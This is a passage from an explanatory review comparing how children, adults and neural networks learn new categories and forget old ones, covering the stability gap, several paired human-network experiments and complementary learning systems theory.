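The horse's score falls to 0.86 and then recovers, although the horse is present at every step. Its score is perfect at the start, so it contributes no error and doesn't change the weights. At first only the zebra changes them, and it lowers $w_1$. The horse begins to raise $w_2$ only after its own score has dropped.

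The drop was avoidable, because the horse's score would have stayed at exactly 1 all the way to (0, 1) if $w_1$ had fallen and $w_2$ had risen by equal amounts. Van de Ven reports that in real networks, too, a straight path leads from the old weights to weights that suit both tasks, with no forgetting along it, but gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used in training, doesn't follow it. More replay can't solve this, so van de Ven concludes that the way training takes its steps has to change.

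Later work supports this. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) phased in each new task instead of switching at once, which made the drop much smaller on a sequence of five picture tasks. *Dynamic gain neuromodulation* reduced the drop with an update rule inspired by the chemical signals that adjust how strongly neurons respond. *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the drop outside picture sorting as well, in programs that learn by trial and reward, when the format of the information they received about their surroundings changed between tasks. These programs too had complete access to their past tasks.

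Van de Ven gives practical reasons to care about a temporary failure. A system that controls something dangerous has to be judged by its worst performance, and an attacker who could influence its training might cause such a failure. Relearning what the network has just lost is also wasteful.

In November 2026, researchers at Groningen and Leuven took up a newer question in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, whether people have a stability gap. The University of Groningen's news article *Vergeetachtig neuraal netwerk laat zien hoe mensen leren* ("Forgetful neural network shows how people learn", 2026) illustrates the idea with a student who knows French and starts Spanish while keeping up refresher lessons in French. If people learn as these networks do, the student's French should get worse at first despite the lessons, and then recover.

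Van de Ven outlines an experiment to test whether people have this drop too. Volunteers would learn one task well, then practise it together with a second, while the experimenter keeps testing them on the first. If people have no such drop, replay alone could not explain how they avoid it, since networks with unlimited replay still have one. The experiments on children cannot answer the question because their designs are different. Darby and Sloutsky's preschoolers, for instance, stopped practising the original pairs during the second game, so their results are closer to ordinary interference. A related project at the University of Groningen, *Temporary Forgetting*, runs until 2029.

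## Experiments that give people and networks the same task

Darby and Sloutsky's preschoolers learned which objects belonged to Mickey Mouse, while McCloskey and Cohen's network learned sums. The material, the amount of practice and the test all differed, so their scores cannot show which learner forgets more. Several research groups have removed some of these differences by giving people and networks the same material and test.

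### What makes a comparison fair

Identical procedures can be unfair, since a three-year-old who recognises horses would fail a test that required her to type "horse". Qiu and Leong summarise the conditions that the psychologist Chaz Firestone set out in 2020 for "species-fair" comparisons. Researchers should give the machine limits like a person's, for example by blurring the edges of each picture, since people see sharply only at the centre of their gaze. They should also give people limits like a machine's, for example by flashing a picture too briefly for a second look. And they should fit the task to each learner, even if that makes the procedures less alike.

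An experiment could meet all of these conditions on the test and still compare a child with years of experience to a network that has seen only the training pictures.

### Invented categories for children and a network

Qiu and Leong, whose five- to seven-year-olds needed few labels, also taught the same categories to a network.

Each of the 24 children learned six invented categories over a video call. To teach "modi", for example, the experimenter showed six pairs of objects for six seconds each. In labeled trials, the experimenter said that both objects were modis or that only one was. In the other trials, the child heard only "Look at these!" The child then picked out the modis from 12 new objects. Shape defined some categories, and size or surface pattern defined others.

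The pairs were either well matched or poorly matched. In a well-matched pair of one modi and one other object, the two differed only in the feature that mattered. In a poorly matched pair of this kind, they differed in other ways too. Two striped modis in a poorly matched pair might also have the same colour, so the child could not tell whether stripes or colour made them modis.

The network was convolutional, meaning it applies the same small sets of weights to every part of a picture. Qiu and Leong trained it 20 times from different random starting points. The table gives the percentage correct.

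| Deciding feature | Pairs | Children, one label | Network, one label | Children, six labels | Network, six labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Well matched | 100 | 53 | 96 | 80 |
| Shape | Poorly matched | 79 | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| Pattern | Well matched | 100 | 68 | 100 | 90 |
| Pattern | Poorly matched | 81 | 72 | 82 | 93 |
| Size | Well matched | 69 | 91 | 100 | 90 |
| Size | Poorly matched | 56 | 100 | 48 | 100 |

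With one label and well-matched pairs, the children made no mistakes on shape, and the network did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With six labels and poorly matched pairs, the network made no mistakes on size, and the children scored 48%. The children would have appeared to learn far better than the network from one example if the experiment had tested only shape, and far worse if it had tested only size.

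The children's results fit the shape bias. Poor matching lowered their scores by about 20 points overall but had no reliable effect on shape categories. Size may have been hard for the children because nouns rarely name things by size, and Qiu and Leong suggest trying adjectives instead. For a network, size may be the easiest feature, since a larger object fills more of the picture. The network's trouble with shape need not be permanent. Qiu and Leong cite work by Feinman and Lake in which simple networks learned a shape bias from three or four examples.

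"One label" also meant something different for each learner. The network went through its training pictures 200 times, while a child saw each pair once. For the pairs without labels, the network still received a signal indicating whether the two objects were of the same kind, which the child had to work out. But the child had nearly seven years of experience looking at and naming things, while the network had no earlier training. Qiu and Leong left pretrained networks for later work.

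The children's scores are also less precise than they look, because the 24 children were spread over 18 conditions, with about eight in each. As Qiu and Leong describe it, a child's score is the number of modis she found out of six, so a child who called everything a modi would have scored 100%. The network's score also counted mistakes on the other objects.

### One handwritten character

In 2015, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum gave adults and machines a purer test of learning from one example, using the Omniglot characters on which Vinyals and colleagues later trained their network. The learner saw one drawing of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character, drawn by someone else, among 20 from the same alphabet.

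Adults chose wrongly 4.5% of the time. An ordinary convolutional network was wrong 13.5% of the time, and a network designed for comparing pairs of pictures was wrong 8% of the time. The researchers' own program was wrong 3.3% of the time, slightly less often than people. It treated each character as a series of pen strokes and had learned from 30 other alphabets how people tend to draw and join strokes.

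The program thus learned from a single example, as people do, by combining a strong built-in assumption about how people produce characters with experience of other alphabets. The networks had similar experience but no built-in knowledge of pen strokes, and they did worse. This is good evidence that inductive bias can replace a lot of data when it suits the material. It is weaker evidence about how people do the task, because the adults had decades of practice in reading and writing, and no children took part.

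A year later, Vinyals and colleagues' network had an error rate of 6.2% on its version of the task. They chose their 20 characters regardless of alphabet, which makes them easier to tell apart, so the result doesn't show that networks had nearly caught up with people.

### Outlines shown for a tenth of a second

Recognising a familiar object from poor evidence tests what the learner already knows. In *Fast and robust visual recognition young children*, Ayzenberg and Lourenco (2024) showed 128 children aged three to five the outline of an object for between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds, with other patterns immediately before and after it. The child then chose between two answers. Some children saw complete outlines, others saw distorted ones, and others saw outlines with pieces missing.

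The four- and five-year-olds did better than guessing in every condition, even at the fastest speed. The three-year-olds did so at every speed when the outlines were complete, but only at 0.2 seconds when the outlines were distorted and only at 0.25 seconds when pieces were missing.

To test the networks, Ayzenberg and Lourenco froze each one, trained a simple classifier on top of it with 5 to 300 ordinary photographs of the objects, and then showed it the outlines. They tried six kinds of classifier and kept the best result, a choice that favoured the networks. Even so, the networks mostly matched only the youngest children, and only when the outlines were shown at the fastest speeds or had pieces missing.

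Recurrence and more varied training pictures both helped the networks. In a recurrent network, later layers send signals back to earlier ones, so the network can process a picture more than once. Size mattered less in this comparison. A recurrent network trained on 1.5 million pictures did at least as well as a standard one that had more than three times as many weights and was trained on 14 million.

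The full article, *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), finds that a range of models matched children only after training on more examples of objects than a child could experience. Temple University (2025) adds that the only models to do better than the children were among those trained on that many examples. The result agrees with what Huber and colleagues found with distorted photographs, and it depends on the same uncertain count of the images a child has seen.

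The children had known airplanes and cars for years, so the experiment did not measure how many examples they had needed to learn them. The order of a child's experience may matter as well as the amount. Indiana University's project *Learning from infant perspective*, which also compares children and machines at picking out named objects, reports that what infants see changes slowly at first and faster later. Networks trained in that order were better at recognising things.

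### Cats, then dogs

Babies cannot choose between answers, but they look longer at things that are new to them. Mareschal, Quinn and French (2002), in *Asymmetric interference in 3- to 4-month-olds’ sequential category learning*, used this to find out whether learning one category disturbs another. Half of the 48 babies saw cats first and half saw dogs first.

| Step | Cats first | Dogs first | Looking time allowed |
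|---|---|---|---|
| Learn a category | 12 cats, two at a time | 12 dogs, two at a time | 90 seconds |
| First test | A new cat beside a new dog | The same | 20 seconds |
| Learn a second category | 4 dogs, two at a time | 4 cats, two at a time | 30 seconds |
| Second test | Another new cat beside another new dog | The same | 20 seconds |

A baby who has learned what cats look like should look longer at a dog than at a new cat. In earlier experiments, babies who had seen cats did look longer at a dog, but babies who had seen dogs did not look longer at a cat.

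Mareschal and colleagues explained this with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. Theirs received ten measurements of each animal in the photographs, such as nose length and the distance between the ears, and had to reproduce them after passing them through a middle layer of eight units. It made larger errors on unfamiliar kinds of animal, so they used the size of the error to stand for how long a baby would look.

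In these photographs, the dogs varied more than the cats. Suppose that cats' noses are 2 to 3 centimetres long and dogs' noses are 2 to 8 (the numbers are invented). A learner who has seen only cats would find a 6-centimetre dog's nose strange, but one who has seen only dogs would find a cat's nose ordinary, like a short dog's. Across the ten measured features, most cats fell within the usual range for dogs, while most dogs fell outside the usual range for cats.

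The same overlap should make interference stronger in one order than the other. Four dogs shown after the cats push the learner's idea of the category well beyond cats, while four cats shown after the dogs lie inside the range it already covers and change little. Fifty networks trained on the babies' schedule showed this pattern. In those that learned cats first, error on new cats rose substantially after the dogs, and the networks no longer treated dogs as much stranger than cats. Those that learned dogs first kept about the same error on dogs after learning cats.

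The prediction was risky because Eimas, Quinn and Cowan had argued in 1994 that a second category should make the first clearer by giving the baby something to contrast it with. The babies behaved as the networks had. Those who began with cats spent 57% of their looking time on the dog in the first test, reliably more than half, and 47% in the second. Those who began with dogs showed no reliable preference in either test.

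French, Mareschal and colleagues (2004), in *The Role of Bottom-Up Processing in Perceptual Categorization*, tested the explanation with new photographs in which the cats varied widely and the dogs looked rather similar. The asymmetry in the first test reversed. Babies who had seen the dogs now spent 73% of their time looking at a new cat, while those who had seen the cats showed no reliable preference. Adults sorted the same photographs into cats and dogs almost without error. The babies had evidently built their categories from the pictures in front of them, with little help from what they already knew about animals. These experiments are therefore unusually clean evidence that babies can learn a category from few examples, in this case 12 photographs in a minute and a half.

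The evidence for interference is weaker. A baby who has just looked at four dogs may lose her preference for a fifth because she is bored with dogs, even if her memory of cats is intact. The other half of the prediction, that learning about cats does not interfere with the dog category, rests on babies showing no preference either before or after they saw the cats. Since they had no preference to begin with, seeing cats could not have removed one.

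The whole procedure also took only a few minutes. Mareschal and colleagues describe it as a study of short-term visual memory and point out that infants remember things for much longer when tested with other methods, such as the crib mobile experiments. The loss of a preference within three minutes is therefore some evidence that a baby's most recent memories can overwrite one another as a network's do, but not that babies lose established categories this way.

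### One garden at a time, or both together

Adults sometimes learn best on the same training schedule on which a neural network does very badly. In *Comparing continual task learning in minds and machines*, Flesch, Balaguer and colleagues (2018) had about 200 adults play a gardening game. On each turn, the player saw one of two gardens and then a tree, and decided whether to plant it. Whether the tree would thrive depended on its leafiness in one garden and on its number of branches in the other. Players had to discover both rules from the points they won and lost.

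Every player had 200 practice turns in each garden. One group finished all 200 in the first garden before going on to the second. A second group switched gardens every 20 turns, a third switched every two turns, and a fourth saw the gardens in random order. Everyone then took the same test, which used new trees, mixed the two gardens at random and showed no points.

The group that had switched gardens only once did best, beating the random-order group by about half a standard deviation. The advantage held even on test turns where the garden had just changed, which this group had hardly practised. Players trained in random order tended to use one compromise rule, a mixture of leafiness and branchiness, in both gardens.

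Flesch and colleagues then trained a convolutional network on pictures of the same trees and gardens. When training mixed the two gardens, the network soon reached the highest possible score on both. When it trained on one garden at a time, its score on the old garden fell to chance after each switch.

Prior knowledge explained part of the difference. Before playing, another group of adults arranged the trees on a screen by how similar they looked. Those who already spread them out by leaves and branches gained most from learning one garden at a time. The researchers gave the network comparable prior knowledge by first training an autoencoder on many trees without gardens. It compressed each tree into two numbers, which turned out to correspond to leafiness and branchiness. Starting from this representation reduced the network's forgetting but did not eliminate it.

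When the researchers changed the rules to combinations of leaves and branches that are hard to put into words, accuracy was about equal across the schedules. People who had learned one garden at a time still kept the two rules more separate but made more random slips.

Flesch, Nagy and colleagues (2023), in *Modelling continual learning in humans with Hebbian context gating*, studied why mixing tasks helps a network even though it confuses people. They trained a simpler network on a similar pair of tasks. During a long block of one task, the cue that identifies the task never changes, so the network can ignore it and later applies the second task's rule to everything. Mixed training forces the network to use the cue, and about a fifth of its inner units came to serve only one task.

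The researchers then changed the network so that some of the cue carried over from one turn to the next, which does no harm within a block but muddles a random sequence. They also added a Hebbian step, which strengthens connections between units that are active together and so ties each cue to its own set of units. Like people, the altered network learned two tasks in a row without forgetting and did worse when they were mixed. Since the researchers designed the changes to reproduce the human results, the match shows that the explanation could work but is weak evidence that brains use it.

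### Plants on a planet

In *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025) dispute the idea that interference affects networks but not people. They analysed data from 305 adults, who learned where six imaginary plants grow on a circular planet in summer and in winter. Within a task, the same rule linked every plant's summer and winter positions. For example, the winter position might always be 120° clockwise from the summer one.

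After 120 practice responses, the participants switched without warning to six new plants. The rule stayed the same for one group, shifted by 30° for the "near" group and shifted by 180° for the "far" group. Finally, everyone returned to the original plants. They still got feedback on their summer answers but not on their winter answers, so the winter answers showed which rule they were now using. Each participant had a matching network that trained on the same plants in the same order.

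Similarity between the old and new rules helped learners initially but caused errors later. Learners in the near group did well on the new plants at first because the old rule was almost right, but many of them used the new rule when they went back to the original plants. Learners in the far group had to learn the new rule from scratch, and then mostly returned to the original rule without trouble.

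The networks showed the same pattern in a more extreme form. They switched entirely to the new rule in the near condition and showed no interference in the far condition. People in the near group were 8 to 31 percentage points more likely than those in the far group to use the wrong rule.

The average hid a split among the 80 participants in the near group who had learned the second rule. When they returned to the original plants, 38 answered by the second rule and 42 went back to the first. Holton and colleagues call the 38 "lumpers" and the 42 "splitters", after Charles Darwin's terms for two sorts of naturalist. They reproduced the difference in networks by changing the size of the random starting weights. Small starting weights lead to rich learning, in which the network has to build its representation from the structure of the task. Large starting weights lead to lazy learning, in which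 the random initial representation already separates the inputs and training mostly adjusts how the network turns that representation into answers.

| Measure (near group) | Splitters | Lumpers | Lazy networks | Rich networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy lost on first meeting the new plants | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy for a plant whose winter position they had to infer | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
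| Accuracy for summer positions, which they had to memorise | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Right about whether a plant came early or late in the study | 90% | 76% | Not tested | Not tested |

An accuracy of 1 means a perfect answer, and random answers would average 0.5. The lumpers were better at applying a rule to a plant they had not practised, and the splitters were better at remembering individual plants, so it is unlikely that either group was simply trying harder. Holton and colleagues also tried networks with common methods for reducing forgetting, including replay, and these resembled the splitters less closely than the lazy networks did.

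The lumpers may not have forgotten the old rule. Participants got no feedback on winter positions, so anyone who suspected that the planet's seasons had shifted would have used the new rule everywhere. The lumpers' poorer memory for when each plant had appeared suggests that at least some of them had merged the two tasks, but it does not rule out this kind of reasoning.

The experiment lasted about 35 minutes, which left little time for any slower process that might protect memories. Holton and colleagues say that people probably have such processes, and that further work is needed to show whether someone who is a lumper in this task is one elsewhere. They also excluded people who failed to learn the first task. The study is still good evidence that adults who learn two similar rules in quick succession are prone to interference much like a network's, and that about half of them avoid it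 by giving up some ability to generalise.

### Why the results conflict

The network in the gardening game forgot everything when it switched between two unrelated rules, while the plant networks kept two opposite rules separate. The difference in their inputs probably explains this. In the gardening game, the same tree could appear in both gardens and need a different answer in each, so the two tasks used nearly the same inputs. In the plant task, each plant had its own input unit. Training on new plants could not change the first-layer weights of the old ones, so it could disturb the old answers only through the second layer, which all plants shared.

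Holton and colleagues found that when the rules were similar, the network represented the new plants in the same way as the old ones, so adjusting the shared layer for the new plants also changed its answers for the old ones. When the rules were opposite, the network ended up representing the two sets of plants at right angles to each other, the case in which Li and Hiratani's formula predicts no damage.

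The human results also conflict. Adults kept two gardens apart after long blocks, but nearly half of the near group confused two sets of plants. In the garden experiment, a picture of the garden on every turn showed which rule applied, and the two rules concerned different features. In the plant experiment, people had only the plants to go by, and the two rules differed by 30°. Either difference could explain the conflict, because neither experiment varied the cue.

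Similar tasks can also interfere with each other when practice is mixed. In *Impact of Task Similarity and Training Regimes on Cognitive Transfer and Interference*, Menghi, Vigano’ and colleagues (2025) taught people a spatial task and a conceptual one. When the two were interleaved, people did worse if the tasks had a similar underlying structure than if they had different ones. So mixing practice across tasks, the standard way to reduce forgetting in networks, can cause confusion in people.

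Many other experiments nevertheless favour mixing. Flesch and colleagues cite advantages for it in sports, translation and mathematics. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* proposes that the better order depends on the task. People tend to learn better in blocks when a short rule covers the task and from a mixture when no such rule exists. The paper links this to the difference between in-context learning and gradual weight change in networks. Only weight change causes catastrophic forgetting, so only that kind of learning needs mixing. This fits the gardening game, where blocks improved accuracy on rules that people could put into words and made no difference on rules they could not.

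The gardeners and the plant learners were all adults, so their results may not apply to young children. Darby and Sloutsky's preschoolers apparently ignored the background colour, which they could have used to work out which game they were playing. A four-year-old might ignore the picture of the garden too. She could then forget the first rule during a long block in the second garden, as the network did.

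## Theories and simulations of two memory systems

Mixing old examples with new ones protects a neural network from forgetting, but no one arranges a child's experiences this way. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) proposed that the brain does the mixing itself, using two memory systems that learn at different speeds. Researchers have since revised this theory of complementary learning systems several times, and some doubt that the brain needs two systems to avoid forgetting.

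### Patients and monkeys without a hippocampus

The theory grew out of studies of brain damage. In 1957 Scoville and Milner described the patient H.M., after an operation had removed large parts of his hippocampus and the surrounding tissue on both sides of the brain. He could form hardly any new memories of facts and events and had lost those from the months before the operation, but his older memories and general intelligence seemed intact. People with similar damage can still acquire skills with practice, such as reading mirror-reversed print. They can even learn facts, very slowly, if somebody repeats them often enough.

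Experiments on animals confirmed that older memories can survive such damage better than recent ones. Zola-Morgan and Squire (1990) taught monkeys which object to choose in each of many pairs, then removed the hippocampal system from some of them. These monkeys got a little over 60% right on pairs learned about a week before the operation and about 70% on pairs learned 11 weeks before, compared with 50% for guessing. Monkeys with an intact hippocampus forgot in the ordinary way, scoring about 80% on recent pairs and 70% on old ones. The operated monkeys' advantage on older pairs was small, but two experiments on rats found a much clearer one.

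After losing the hippocampus, the animals did better on older lessons, so the copy of each memory outside it must have grown stronger after the teaching stopped. Two copies that only faded, quickly in the hippocampus and slowly elsewhere, would not explain this result, because the remaining copy would be weaker for older lessons.

### How the two systems work together

McClelland and colleagues explain the growth of that second copy in five steps:

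1. An experience, such as seeing a penguin, produces a pattern of activity across the neocortex. The connections between the active neurons change slightly, too little to bring the event back later.
2. The hippocampus receives a compressed version of the pattern. A small set of its neurons represents this particular combination of things, and the connections among them change a lot.
3. When part of the pattern recurs, for instance when the child hears "penguin", the hippocampus fills in the rest and reinstates the whole pattern in the neocortex. The child remembers the penguin.
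4. The hippocampus also reinstates the pattern during rest, sleep and reminiscence. Each replay changes the neocortical connections a little more, in between other experiences and other replays.
5. After enough repetitions, the neocortex can produce the pattern without the hippocampus.

The hippocampus can learn quickly because its memories overlap little. If each memory used a random 500 of 1,000 neurons, two memories would share about 250. If each used only 20, two memories would usually share none, so storing one wouldn't disturb the other. The neocortex uses overlapping patterns, so, like a network with shared weights, it can generalise but is vulnerable to interference.

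The hippocampal code represents combinations of items, such as "the cap with the turtle", as well as single items. Darby and Sloutsky suggested that preschoolers have trouble storing memories of such combinations.

Some evidence for replay already existed. Wilson and McNaughton recorded from 50 to 100 hippocampal neurons at once in rats. Neurons that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together when it rested or slept afterwards, but not when it slept beforehand. The theory also requires the hippocampus to then reinstate patterns in the neocortex, and McClelland and colleagues acknowledged that there was little direct evidence for this.

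### Teaching a network about penguins

McClelland and colleagues used a simulation to show why the neocortex should not learn new facts at once. Their network, which David Rumelhart designed in 1990, received a name and a relation, such as "robin" and "can", and had to give everything that completed the sentence, here "grow", "move" and "fly". They trained it in small steps on facts about two trees, two flowers, two birds, two fish and broader classes such as "animal", going through the whole set 500 times.

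After 25 rounds, the network's representations grouped the living things more or less at random, with the oak next to the canary. After 200 rounds they separated plants from animals, and after 500 they also separated trees from flowers and birds from fish. Nobody had programmed this hierarchy into the network. Things with many properties in common came to have similar representations, since the same connections could then produce the shared properties. This structure let the network learn from very little. When the researchers taught it only what a sparrow is (a bird, an animal, a living thing), while continuing to train it on the old facts, it also gave correct answers about what sparrows can do and have.

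Penguins were harder to learn because they are birds that swim and cannot fly. The researchers taught the trained network about them in two ways. In focused learning, they trained it only on the penguin facts. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the old set and continued training it on all of them.

With focused learning, the network learned the penguin facts much faster, but it came to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as able to swim and unable to fly. Its answers about birds got much worse, while those about fish improved slightly, since a penguin can do everything a fish can in this set of facts. With interleaved learning, the network learned less from each presentation of the penguin, but its old knowledge suffered almost no interference. In the two-weight example of the horse and the zebra, practice on one animal likewise corrects only that animal's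 error.

The damage was milder than in McCloskey and Cohen's network, whose lists were arbitrary. McClelland and colleagues also mention a possible parallel in real brains. Michael Merzenich had told them that highly repetitive hand movements can make neighbouring parts of sensory cortex lose their separate roles, and that therapy with a mixture of exercises can reverse the resulting loss of coordination.

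### Why the slow learner has to be slow

The argument for slow learning does not depend on penguins or on this network. Suppose a learner keeps a running estimate, $w$, of how likely a bird is to fly. After each bird, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what it has just seen:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \epsilon\,(o - w)$$

Here $o$ is 1 if the bird flies and 0 if it does not, and $\epsilon$ is the learning rate. If the estimate is 0.9 and the next bird is a penguin, a rate of 1 changes the estimate to 0, a rate of 0.5 to 0.45, and a rate of 0.01 to 0.891. Only the low rate produces an estimate that reflects many birds. Small steps also help networks because the best value for one weight depends on the others, and large simultaneous changes can undo one another.

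However, large steps are best for a learner with little experience. The fifth bird should move the estimate by a fifth of the difference between them, and the thousandth by a thousandth. McClelland and colleagues therefore suggested that the neocortex may learn quickly early in life and then slow down. Their only direct evidence was weak. H.M.'s operation had erased about three years of memories, while similar damage in a group of older patients had erased about ten. Fast early learning might also help explain why adults remember almost nothing from infancy. A baby's hippocampus would have stored events in terms of neocortical patterns that changed soon afterwards, so later cues would no longer match the stored memories.

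This suggestion complicates the usual view that children are good continual learners, because a neocortex that learns faster should also be more prone to interference. It would then need the hippocampus to protect it even more than an adult neocortex does.

### How long the transfer takes

McClelland and colleagues reduced the process to two equations. The strength of the hippocampal memory, $S_h$, fades at a steady rate $D_h$. The neocortical memory, $S_c$, grows with replay at a rate $C$ and fades at a rate $D_c$:

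$$S_h(t) = S_h(0)\,e^{-D_h t}, \qquad \frac{dS_c}{dt} = C\,S_h\,(1 - S_c) - D_c\,S_c$$

The table shows the strengths these equations give with the parameter values that best fitted the monkey data ($D_h$ = 0.035, $C$ = 0.02 and $D_c$ = 0.003 per day).

| Time since the lesson | Hippocampus | Neocortex |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 2 weeks | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| 4 weeks | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| 8 weeks | 0.14 | 0.40 |

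A monkey that lost its hippocampus on the day of the lesson would keep a memory of strength 0.10, and one that lost it eight weeks later would keep 0.40. The neocortex often does not learn details that belong to only one event before the hippocampal memory fades. What many events have in common gets more practice and is retained. The child in Vlach's account likewise remembers dogs but not the park, though Vlach attributes this to forgetting and reminders.

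The equations fit other experiments only with very different parameter values. The fitted half-life of the hippocampal memory is about three days for rats that learned which flavour of food another rat had eaten, two weeks for rats that received shocks in a particular place, and nearly two years for adults who answered questions about old television programmes. McClelland and colleagues offer reasons for this range, including species, age and how much the event mattered. But they chose the values separately for each experiment, so the fits are only weak evidence for the theory.

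### Three revisions

The original theory implied that the neocortex always learns new facts slowly. In 2007 Tse and colleagues reported an experiment, described by Hwu and Krichmar (2020), that seemed to contradict this. Rats first learned an arrangement of food wells, each with a different food, and then encountered two new wells. They learned the new wells very quickly because these fitted a layout, or schema, that the rats already knew. Removing the hippocampus two days later did not erase the new memories, so the neocortex had evidently taken them over by then.

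McClelland (2013), in *Incorporating Rapid Neocortical Learning of New Schema-Consistent Information Into Complementary Learning Systems*, returned to the network trained on living things and found that it could do something similar. It learned new facts quickly and with little interference when they were consistent with what it had already learned. Learning inconsistent facts quickly, as with the penguin, caused interference. The neocortex may therefore have no fixed learning speed. An ordinary new bird requires only small changes to connections that already work for birds, while a flightless one that swims requires the network to build a new distinction.

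The penguin network kept its old knowledge by replaying all of it, which a brain with years of memories could hardly do after every new fact. In 2020, McClelland, McNaughton and Andrew Lampinen used simplified networks to show that a new item can be split into two parts. One part fits distinctions the network already makes, such as animal or plant, and the network can learn it fast without interleaving. The other part needs a new distinction, and the network has to learn it gradually, mixed with old items. Only old items that overlap with the new one are at risk of being forgotten, so to learn about penguins safely, the network should practise robins and canaries but can leave out oaks and roses. This makes the theory more plausible, since a brain could replay a few related items in a night.

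Weinan Sun and colleagues (2023) asked why some memories seem to depend on the hippocampus permanently. They simulated an environment that produces experiences, a "notebook" that stores them exactly, as the hippocampus might, and a "student" network that learns from the notebook's replays. When the environment was fully predictable, more replay always helped the student. When experiences were partly random, replay helped at first but then made the student worse at predicting new cases, because it began to learn the random details too. For example, a child who replayed a memory of one limping penguin often enough might come to expect all penguins to limp.

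Sun and colleagues concluded that the brain should transfer a memory only as far as this improves generalisation, and leave the rest in the hippocampus. Their result explains why copying a whole memory could be harmful. It is less clear how a brain could tell, soon after an event, which parts of the event will turn out to be predictable.

### One network with room to spare

Hewson, Sloman and Dubova (2024), in *One system for learning and remembering episodes and rules*, argue that a single network can both learn rules and remember episodes if it is big enough. They trained networks on ten examples, each a list of five numbers with a set of correct answers. A rule determined part of each answer and chance determined the rest, so the networks had to learn both a rule and some arbitrary facts. The networks then learned a second set of answers that interfered with the first.

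A network's capacity is defined relative to the smallest network that could memorise all the examples, and the simulations tested networks with 0.5, 1, 10 and 100 times that network's number of inner units. Over 100 runs of each simulation, the networks with 10 or 100 times the minimum learned the rule and the individual facts better, and kept more of both after the second set.

This result challenges a central assumption of the 1995 argument, that a slow learner keeps only an overall estimate, which each example adjusts, and not the examples themselves. A network with plenty of spare units can in effect keep both. McClelland and colleagues knew that reducing overlap would reduce forgetting, but they expected the network to lose its ability to generalise. Hewson and colleagues' larger networks kept that ability.

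Still, a child learns far more than ten short lists. A network 100 times bigger than it needs to be for ten examples has no spare capacity for a thousand, unless they have a lot in common. The networks also forgot less, but they still forgot some of what they had learned. And a single network of this kind doesn't obviously explain why H.M. lost the ability to form new memories but kept old ones. Hewson and colleagues have weakened the argument that a brain must have two memory systems, but their simulations don't undermine the evidence that human brains do have two, which comes mostly from patients and animals.

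### A hippocampus that learns categories

In the standard theory, the neocortex learns categories slowly, but children and adults can learn a category within minutes. *A neural network model of hippocampal contributions to category learning* proposes that the hippocampus contains a fast version of both memory systems. Its model has two routes through the hippocampus. The longer one learns quickly and passes through regions where few neurons are active, so memories overlap little. The direct one allows more overlap and learns at a tenth of the speed, which is still much faster than the neocortex.

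One simulation used 15 invented satellites in three categories. Satellites in the same category shared most of their parts, but most also had one part of their own. The model learned these unique parts at about the same pace as people had. When the researchers disabled the long route, the model could no longer recall them at all. With only the long route working, it recalled them slightly better than the intact model did. The model learned the shared parts mainly through the direct route, which was also better at applying this knowledge to new satellites. The two routes divided the learning in the same way in two other category tasks.

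The evidence from patients is mixed. McClelland and colleagues cite experiments in which people with hippocampal damage were as good as others at judging whether new items belonged with a set they had studied. The article on the hippocampal model cites later work that tends to find partial deficits, which would fit the model because it allows other regions to contribute. In the model's third task, where the categories overlapped heavily, the researchers had to slow the direct route further because it did not learn properly at the usual speed. The direct route therefore faces some of the same trade-off between learning quickly and handling overlap as the neocortex.

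### Separate branches of one neuron

In the remaining account, the protection occurs inside individual neurons. A neuron receives most of its input on branching fibres called dendrites. SyNergy's *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026) describes a model by Sebastian Onasch and colleagues in which each neuron has several of these branches. Inhibitory neurons determine which branches can change in a given context, and the connections on the other branches stay fixed. One neuron can then take part in several memories, each stored on a different branch.

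*Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*, a preprint, describes a model whose groups of neurons, called assemblies, could overlap without erasing one another. Part of an input was enough to bring back a whole assembly. In one test, the model used accompanying sounds to distinguish pictures that looked the same, separating them by their patterns on the dendrites.

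The Transmitter's *How brains prevent ‘catastrophic forgetting’* (2026) reports that the mechanism still needs experimental confirmation, though parts of it already have some. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* cites a 2015 experiment by Cichon and Gan in which different movement tasks changed different dendrites in living animals. When the researchers silenced one type of inhibitory neuron in mice, the tasks often affected the same branches, and learning one task disturbed the other.

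The model depends on the inhibition tracking the context correctly, which resembles the easier tests for networks, where the network is given the identity of the task. A child looking at a picture book with both sparrows and penguins may have no signal of the context, and preschoolers seem to ignore some of the signals they do have. However, the dendritic mechanism is compatible with two memory systems and could reduce how much replay the neocortex needs.

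### What a simulation can establish

The penguin network shows that mixing is enough to prevent interference, and Hewson and colleagues' networks show that one system can sometimes retain both rules and single facts. These simulations show what is possible, but they don't show which method a brain uses, because several very different mechanisms produce the same behaviour.

A model provides much better evidence when it predicts something that nobody has yet observed. *Inhibitory tone in the dentate gyrus dynamically prioritizes memory flexibility or stability* (Marcos, 2026) combined a model with experiments on mice. The dentate gyrus is the part of the hippocampus that does most to keep similar memories apart. Reducing inhibition there while mice had overlapping experiences helped them tell the experiences apart later. The model predicted that this would also make memories more vulnerable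 to interference, and that more inhibition would stabilise memories but blur similar ones together. Further experiments confirmed both predictions. These results support this model of one region in mice, but do not test the larger claim that the hippocampus gradually trains the neocortex.

### One new animal

Suppose a four-year-old who knows sparrows and robins sees penguins for the first time, on a single trip to the zoo. Each account has implications for her case, although none of the simulations modelled such a child.

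| Account | What should happen to her memory | What would count against the account |
|---|---|---|
| Original theory | The hippocampus holds the penguin at first. It becomes lasting knowledge through replay and reminders. | She keeps it for years with no replay or reminder. |
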